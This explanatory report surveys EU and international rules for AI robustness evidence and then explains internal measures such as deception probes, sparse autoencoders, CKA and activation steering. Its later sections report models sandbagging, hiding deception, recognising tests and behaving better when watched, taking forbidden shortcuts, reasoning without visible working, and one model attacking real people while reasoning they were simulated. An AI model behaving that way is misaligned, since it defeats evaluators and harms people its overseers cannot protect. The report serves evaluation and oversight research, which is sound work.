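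The questionnaire covers intended purpose, staff competence, data, training, evaluation and monitoring. The notified bodies regard a network that stays fixed after training as certifiable in principle, and generally exclude one that keeps learning in use. Auditors can ask how a manufacturer interprets its model, but the questionnaire gives them no measure of internal representations to check.

### Industrial safety: keeping the network out of the critical path

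IEC 61508 is the main reference for safety-related electronics in industry. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) notes that it is not a harmonised European standard, though companies often use it where none applies. IEC 61508 ranks safety functions by integrity level from 1 to 4. It neither recommends nor advises against using AI to correct faults at level 1, but advises against it at the higher levels.

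ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, technology that they can't fully review but can make safe enough with additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods exist yet. Measures of a network's internal representations might one day be among the additional methods for the second class. The same ISO/IEC committee is turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, whose three parts (requirements, guidance and examples) were still in development in 2025.

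The report also covers an older solution, in which a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. For example, a neural network may steer a robot arm while a light barrier cuts the power whenever a person comes too close. The safety argument then depends on the barrier, so the network needs far less robustness evidence of any kind. This doesn't work for the pedestrian detector, because no simple sensor can reliably tell a person from a lamp post.

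European law is stricter where the network itself performs the safety function. The 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

### A robustness specification and two certificates

DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German document published in 2020, deals specifically with the robustness of AI. It separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to ordinary corruption such as noise, and sets quality requirements for both across the life cycle. The evidence comes from the network's outputs, even when an attack uses its weights. Becker and colleagues explain that a DIN SPEC needs only its authors' consensus, so it has less authority than a full DIN standard, though it can become one.

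Since 2021 LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, has offered a certificate for the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. This certificate is therefore closer to one for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, than to a product certificate.

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, set out to certify applications themselves. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes its audit catalogue, which covers software security, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. The catalogue is restricted to low-risk uses of supervised learning. Winter and colleagues call neural networks "glass boxes" rather than black boxes because anyone with access can reproduce every numerical operation, but they add that the interactions are too complex for a person to follow the decision as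 a whole. An auditor therefore needs a validated way to interpret activations as well as access to them.

### Why these schemes need a bounded use

Winter and colleagues chose supervised learning because its problem is well defined, which allows well-defined rules for judging a solution. They make the usual statistical assumption that the training data and the future data come from the same unchanging process. A test score predicts performance in use only if this assumption holds. An operational design domain or a medical device's intended use serves a similar purpose by specifying which future inputs the test data must represent.

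How serious an error is also depends on the use. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but unacceptable for emergency braking. EASA's (2026) summary for Asian and Pacific regulators makes the assurance effort depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. Neither the risk nor the degree of reliance is known for a model whose users decide what to do with it.

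General-purpose models lack this boundary. In its guidance on off-the-shelf models, EASA asks the developer to analyse and deactivate the functions an application doesn't use. If an airline used a large language model to sort maintenance reports, the model could also translate, write code and give medical advice. These abilities depend on the same weights, so the airline couldn't disable the unused ones by removing a module. It could filter inputs and outputs, but it would need evidence that the filters work. Unfamiliar inputs are also hard to detect, because it is unclear what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet.

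The airline could still define a narrow task, test the complete application on representative reports and have a person check the results. A sector scheme could assess that application, but the assessment would not carry over to a bank that used the same model to answer customers.

| Document or scheme | Force and status | Robustness evidence | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance; specifications proposed in 2025 | Tests across the ODD and in adverse conditions | Not required; possible under explainability |
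| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; publication due December 2026 | Performance against set thresholds | None in public summaries |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, 2022 | Tests of triggering conditions | Not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Verification within an assurance argument | Possible through the argument |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Whatever supports the safety case | Possible through the argument |
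| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft, 2025 | Results by patient group, site and equipment | Not requested |
| Notified bodies' questionnaire | No legal force; supports audits under binding law | Data, evaluation and monitoring records | No set measure |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report, 2024 | Additional methods and separate safety functions | No requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development in 2025 | Requirements to follow from TR 5469 | Not settled |
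| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | Voluntary specification, 2020 | Resistance to attacks and corruption | Not required |
| LNE certificate | Voluntary, since 2021 | Sound evaluation processes | Not certified |
| TÜV Austria catalogue | Voluntary, 2021; low-risk uses | Functional requirements and data quality | No named measure |

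## What EU law and voluntary schemes ask of general-purpose models

Sector schemes depend on a known use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. EU law deals with this by regulating uses and models separately. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems with high-risk uses, including robustness. Companies that develop general-purpose models have other duties, which don't include passing a conformity assessment.

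### Two regimes in one law

High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, and systems used for certain sensitive purposes. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, credit scoring and sorting job applications among these purposes.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life, but the article sets no thresholds. Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backup systems are one way to achieve it. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, so a provider who tests a camera system in fog and then against altered pixels is gathering evidence for two legal requirements. In ISO/IEC 25059, by contrast, robustness also covers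 adversarial inputs. The draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, follows Article 15's division. Adversarial examples are listed in the summary of the draft by StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts.

The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most of the sensitive purposes, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems. An independent notified body must assess biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing assessment procedure.

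Article 15 doesn't mention activations or representations. Under Annex VII, which governs the notified body's work, the body can demand access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, if all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient. These parameters are the network's weights and biases, from which an assessor can compute every activation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps this rule for AI in products such as medical devices. Notified bodies may therefore examine a model's internals, but nobody has to submit findings about them.

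Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. These providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

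The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens.

Article 55 doesn't specify whether to evaluate a model's outputs or its internals. It also has a different purpose from Article 15. An Article 55 evaluation might show that a model almost never helps with a biological weapon, even under thousands of attempted jailbreaks, but it doesn't have to show that the model summarizes medical notes equally well when they contain typing errors.

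### A general-purpose model inside a high-risk system

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications using a language model it accesses over the internet. The company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to show that the whole tool meets Article 15. Using only outputs, it could check, for example, whether the ranking changes when applicants reformat their CVs. But it would need the model developer's help to learn why the ranking changed, or to find out in advance that the developer planned to replace the model.

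The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the necessary information, capabilities, "technical access and other assistance". Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

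The law doesn't define "technical access". It could mean a test account, a guarantee that the model version won't change, or a feed of activations. The law therefore permits internal evidence, but access to it depends on the contract, and a small software company may struggle to get more than a test account.

Article 25(2) applies when someone turns a finished system, such as an ordinary chatbot, into a high-risk one. That person becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply documentation, information about known failure modes and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider avoids this duty if it clearly specifies, perhaps with only a sentence in the terms of use, that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

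The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. If the law requires third-party assessment of such a system, the Office is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body. This role is narrow because it excludes AI in regulated products, and among systems for sensitive purposes, only biometric ones can need third-party assessment.

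The amendment also creates a separate designation code for notified bodies that assess generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. A body approved to assess image classifiers needs this additional designation before it can assess a chatbot. The code determines who may assess such systems but doesn't specify what evidence they must use.

### Deferred duties

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems for the listed sensitive purposes now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The dates for general-purpose models didn't change.

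A system already on the market by its deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. An application-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without any Article 15 evidence. Replacing the language model inside it would probably count as a significant change, although the amendment doesn't address that case.

Machinery is now handled separately. The Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards made for the AI Act.

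### Where the robustness standard went

The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists the ten areas in which the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted a shortcut, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they can publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

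The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed the enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on Portail Qualité, the site of Luxembourg's standards office, lists the standard as published in July 2026, but the Parliament's timeline puts publication in October.

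EN 18286 supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. It can require a company to have a testing procedure, but it isn't the standard for how robust a system must be or how to measure robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The presumption of conformity still depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal, and the announcement doesn't mention a citation.

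Robustness belongs to another standard, prEN 18229, and the catalogues disagree about which part. In February 2026 the draft had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The committee has since divided it more finely. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5. Together with the Luxembourg list, this gives five parts:

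| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Portail Qualité |
| 2 | Transparency | Portail Qualité |
| 3 | Human oversight | Portail Qualité |
| 4 | Accuracy | StandICT.eu |
| 5 | Robustness | DIN |

Some sources still use an outdated label for Part 2. DIN lists it under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency, so the document probably is too. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also names Part 2 as the future robustness standard.

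DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the Part 5 project and lists no draft. The drafters probably have earlier text to work from, because the working group had a combined text on accuracy and robustness nearly ready for the Commission in February. That text is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentions internal representations.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission points providers to a code of practice instead.

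### Evaluation methods in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet the duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the companies that signed it that year, while Meta declined. Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed this chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold.

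Measure 3.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to conduct evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its examples are question sets, task-based tests, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations, studies of how much a model helps people, stand-ins for classified tests, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it. Nearly all of these measure a model's behavior. Interpretability isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive.

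The phrase "state-of-the-art" could later come to cover internal measures. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If researchers agreed that a particular probe detects deception better than any test of outputs, a signatory would have trouble justifying an evaluation without it. But the Code doesn't say who decides when a method has become state-of-the-art, so a provider and the AI Office could disagree.

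Evaluations also need internal validity, which here means accurate results that are free of methodological shortcomings. One suggested way to show this is to use "transparency-increasing techniques", such as reasoning traces that represent the model's inner workings. A reasoning trace is text the model writes before its answer, so it is an output even when users never see it. A model can write a plausible trace that doesn't match the computation behind its answer. Traces can give evaluators some evidence about a model's internals, but the suggestion doesn't require anyone to measure activations.

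Signatories must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One technique is to fine-tune the model and test it again. If its score on dangerous chemistry questions rises from 30% to 70% after brief further training that contains no chemistry, the first score probably understated its ability. This is a white-box method because fine-tuning changes the weights, but the evidence consists of two test scores.

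The chapter treats robustness mainly as a property of safeguards, which under Measure 5.1 must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. It also lists unreliable performance and a lack of explainability as possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories must consider both, but the list sets no measure for either.

### What outside evaluators can see

Providers must generally have independent external evaluators test a model. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this requirement remained despite earlier discussions about removing it. A signatory is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one, or if the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator.

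After release, under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought (reasoning traces), and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Access to the least-mitigated version is valuable because evaluators can see what the model can do when refusals don't block them. A provider can grant access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs and receive outputs. It can also provide access on its own hardware or premises, or publish the weights. Only publishing the weights necessarily gives evaluators access to the model's internals, so Measure 3.5 permits such access but doesn't require it.

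The exemption for similarly safe models also relies on outputs. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would increase the risk. Identical outputs can come from very different internals, as in the picture-drawing networks. A provider that never examines the internals of the two models won't know of such a difference, and the test gives it no incentive to examine them.

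### The Commission's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the AI Act provides the strongest legal route to a model's internals. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check a provider's compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would reveal little about a network's representations, because they depend on the weights.

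The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets out the access evaluators can be given to a model. This may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is interacting with it. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and train a model to pass them.

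The regulation doesn't define "system state". In a running language model, the activations change with every token while the weights stay fixed, so the natural technical reading includes activations. An evaluator who could modify the activations could test an interpretation of them, for example by suppressing a pattern thought to represent "this is a test" and checking whether the model's answers change. Even if the term excludes activations, an evaluator with the weights and enough computing power could run the model and record them.

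These rules permit the use of a model's internals and require providers to cooperate once the Commission asks. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and conditions, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to request activations. The rules do not list measurements, set a threshold or give a method for interpreting the results.

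The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider their ties to any provider, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep what they see confidential. The independence rule could exclude many of the people best qualified to study a frontier model's internals, since the companies that build the models conduct or fund much of that research.

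Unlike a conformity assessment, an Article 92 evaluation isn't required before a model goes on sale. The AI Office chooses when to conduct one. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

### Red teaming and generated text in ISO/IEC drafts

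Two ISO/IEC specifications in preparation are more relevant to general-purpose models than the 24029 series. TS 42119-7 covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or careless users and try to make a system fail. TS 42119-8 covers the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed the whole 42119 series as under development, although Part 2 had already been published.

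Neither text is public, so their titles are the main guide to what evidence will count. A red team usually reports the failures it provoked, even if it used gradients to find them, and assessing the quality of answers means assessing outputs. Either document could still mention activations as an aid, for instance in choosing which prompts to try, but for now evidence from internals is neither required nor excluded.

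ISO/IEC members have also approved ISO/IEC 26200, a project on evaluating large language models. The plan described by ETUC includes testing methods, performance criteria and risk management, but doesn't mention internal representations.

### Testing guidance in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) suggests "analysis of embeddings" as one way to explain a model, alongside gradient-based attributions and counterfactual prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage inside a model. Analysts can get representation-level evidence by studying which passages have similar embeddings in a hidden layer. Gradient-based attributions usually trace an output back to parts of the input, and analysts can use counterfactual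 prompts by looking only at outputs.

NIST suggests this as one action among many and gives no formula, threshold or test of whether the analysis is reliable. A company could follow the profile by using counterfactual prompts alone. NIST's more recent work on testing focuses on outputs. AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks that score language models' answers.

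## How internal measures of language models work and what they have found

An evaluator who obtained a language model's activations under the EU's access rules would still have to choose how to study them. A probe estimates one chosen property from the activations, a sparse autoencoder splits them into features, a similarity measure compares whole patterns, and steering changes them to test the effect on the output.

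For each token, a language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer takes the list as input and adds to its values. Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta has published, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in the list. A 1,000-token conversation therefore produces about 655 million of these numbers, called activations, not counting those of the units inside each layer.

### Linear probes

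A linear probe turns the list into a single score:

s = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, one per activation, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that a property is present. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, −0.5 and 2, and a constant of −3, the score is 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 3 = 0.5, and p is 62%.

To train a probe, an analyst records the activations for labelled texts, such as urgent and routine messages to a hospital, and adjusts w and b until the score separates the two groups. A quicker method is to subtract one average from the other:

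w = (average a for urgent messages) − (average a for routine messages)

Suppose the hospital's model labels an urgent message "routine" once it contains typing errors. An output test records only the wrong label. If a probe in a middle layer still reads "urgent", the model encoded the urgency and later layers failed to use it. If the probe also reads "routine", the typing errors probably disrupted the encoding itself. A probe can also give an early warning while the label is still correct. If its score falls from 4 to 0.3, for example, that suggests a few more errors could change the label.

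A probe shows only that information is available in the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something that accompanies the property it was meant to detect, such as exclamation marks in urgent messages.

### Probes for deception

Deception is a good test of whether internal measures add information beyond a model's answers, because a deceptive answer can look the same as an honest one. If a model deliberately fails a chemistry test, an examiner who sees only the answers can't tell whether it knew the chemistry.

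In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple examples. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another contained responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then applied the probes to more realistic situations in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation.

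The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Those figures are less reassuring if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough as a robust defence. Internal detectors can also fail under pressure.

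It is also hard to establish what such a probe detects. One of the team's simpler probes uses the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that the probe's builders reversed the intuitive direction based on their test results. The paper also examines how lie detectors fail when a model plays a role, since it can then say something false without trying to deceive anyone. To remove the accidental cues in earlier training data, the paper proposes training on elementary facts, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, with answers that conflict with the instructions.

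### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

a′ = Df + d

Here f holds the strength of each feature and a′ is the reconstruction of the original activations. E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are constants. Training minimises

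‖a − a′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many strong features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a model has two activations, 1.2 and 1.6, and the autoencoder has three features, pointing in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly from the first two features, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8λ. The third feature alone, with a strength of 2, also rebuilds them exactly, but at a penalty of 2λ, so training favours it. An analyst then reads the texts that activate this feature most strongly and names the feature.

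Internal measures are useful to assessors mainly because they can reveal unexpected problems. For example, a model might summarise a patient's notes acceptably with and without typing errors, even though a feature for drug allergies disappears in the misspelt version. An output test would not reveal this until someone asked the model about allergies.

The feature names are interpretations, though, and the autoencoder's reconstruction always loses some information. The usual summary scores are also weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, because autoencoders fitted to untrained networks with random weights can score well too.

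### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2019, compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. They can come from two models, two layers, or one layer before and after a perturbation. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables with one row per prompt and one column per unit, with each column shifted to average zero. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for patterns that match apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale.

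With a single unit in each table, CKA is the squared correlation. If a unit's activations are −3, −1, 1 and 3 on four clean prompts, and −1, −3, 3 and 1 on the misspelt versions, then CKA is 12² / (20 × 20) = 0.36. The unit still separates the first two prompts from the last two, but the misspelling reverses the order within each pair.

An assessor could run a model on clean and misspelt versions of 1,000 messages and compute the CKA between the two sets of representations at every layer. If CKA rose from 0.6 in an early layer to 0.98 in a middle one, most of the errors' effect on the representation would have disappeared by then. If it stayed low until the last few layers, the errors would still be altering the representation late in the computation, even if the final labels were identical. Comparing a model before and after an update in the same way could show which layers had changed most.

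CKA can't show whether a difference matters, and it is also affected by some changes that don't alter a network's outputs. In the small network with units h₁ and h₂, multiplying h₂ by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves every output unchanged, but CKA between the original and rescaled networks is only about 0.83 for the inputs 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

### Activation steering

Steering tests whether an internal direction influences the output. The analyst adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running:

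a′ = a + αv

where v is the direction and α the strength of the change. A negative α suppresses whatever v represents. With v scaled to length 1, the analyst can also remove the direction entirely:

a′ = a − (v · a)v

If the activations a are (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then v · a is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from a gives new activations of (1.44, −1.08), which have no component along v.

The direction can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or pairs of contrasting texts. The analyst compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. Any large enough disturbance can alter a model's behaviour, so a convincing experiment also needs control directions of the same length that are unrelated to the property.

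The measurements are of the model's outputs, but they are used to draw conclusions about what an internal representation does. For instance, an assessor could learn whether a model's refusal of a dangerous request depends on a representation of danger or of exam-like wording. An ordinary output test shows the refusal but not which representation it depends on.

A vector's name doesn't always predict its effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built vectors for emotions from stories about characters who experience them. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, adding vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and adding vectors for negative emotions reduced them. These results come from *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model.

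### Why test recognition weakens output-based evidence

A test of outputs is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Language models increasingly show signs of telling tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The term covers anything from a remark in a model's reasoning that a scenario looks artificial to a pattern of activations that differs between tests and real requests, so it needn't imply consciousness.

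Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as tests and in 10% of all others. If it treats 90% of an evaluator's scenarios as tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

In real use, where the model might treat only 5% of situations as tests, the rate would be about 9.6%. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

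The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. In December 2026, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee how these systems behave, so oversight has to catch problems that testing misses.

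In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from only one test, and it doesn't show that the model concluded it was being evaluated or acted on the possibility. Because almost every run included such reasoning, an evaluator could hardly compare runs with and without it.

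A model's written reasoning is also an output, so reading it is no longer the obvious remedy. 凤凰网 also reports that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work can also consider, without writing anything down, whether it is being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

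Earlier figures support this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An assessor who counted only disclosures would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months.

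### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Someone can test this without access to activations, by adding or removing cues that suggest a test. The results so far conflict.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a programming task that offered an obvious forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

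In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, upwards if the stated purpose was correct and downwards if it was wrong. Safety tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is if the model misidentifies the test's purpose.

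A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

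### What developers found inside the models

Probes were an early way to look in a model's activations for signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as evaluations, which suggests that the model represents those tests as artificial.

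Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is a more direct example, because its outputs suggested a great improvement but outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that its deception rates were low partly because it recognized the tests (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* therefore includes experiments on the model's internals, both in honeypots (scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior) and in longer audits.

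Anthropic found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. According to the AI newsletter Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these features activated when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed test-related directions. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, these directions came from sparse autoencoder features and from contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional. With the directions suppressed, the model spoke much less about being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often.

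This experiment is the strongest kind of evidence in this field for the value of internal measures, because it changed only the activations and kept the scenarios and instructions the same. The ordinary test results depended partly on a representation that real situations might not activate. The experiment doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because suppressing a direction puts the network into a state it may never reach by itself.

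A related experiment used outputs and reached a similar conclusion. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding test awareness reduced it.

Later system cards give mixed results:

- For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite of extreme scenarios. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often mentioned being tested and probably recognised the tests even when it didn't mention them.
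- In Claude Mythos Preview, internal signs that the model suspected a test appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*. Suppressing them made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effect on deception.
- For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic repeated the experiment with the same three contrasting directions, and deception rose more than it had in earlier models.
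- The internals of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour so far.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge rates the signs of test recognition from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the recognition to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

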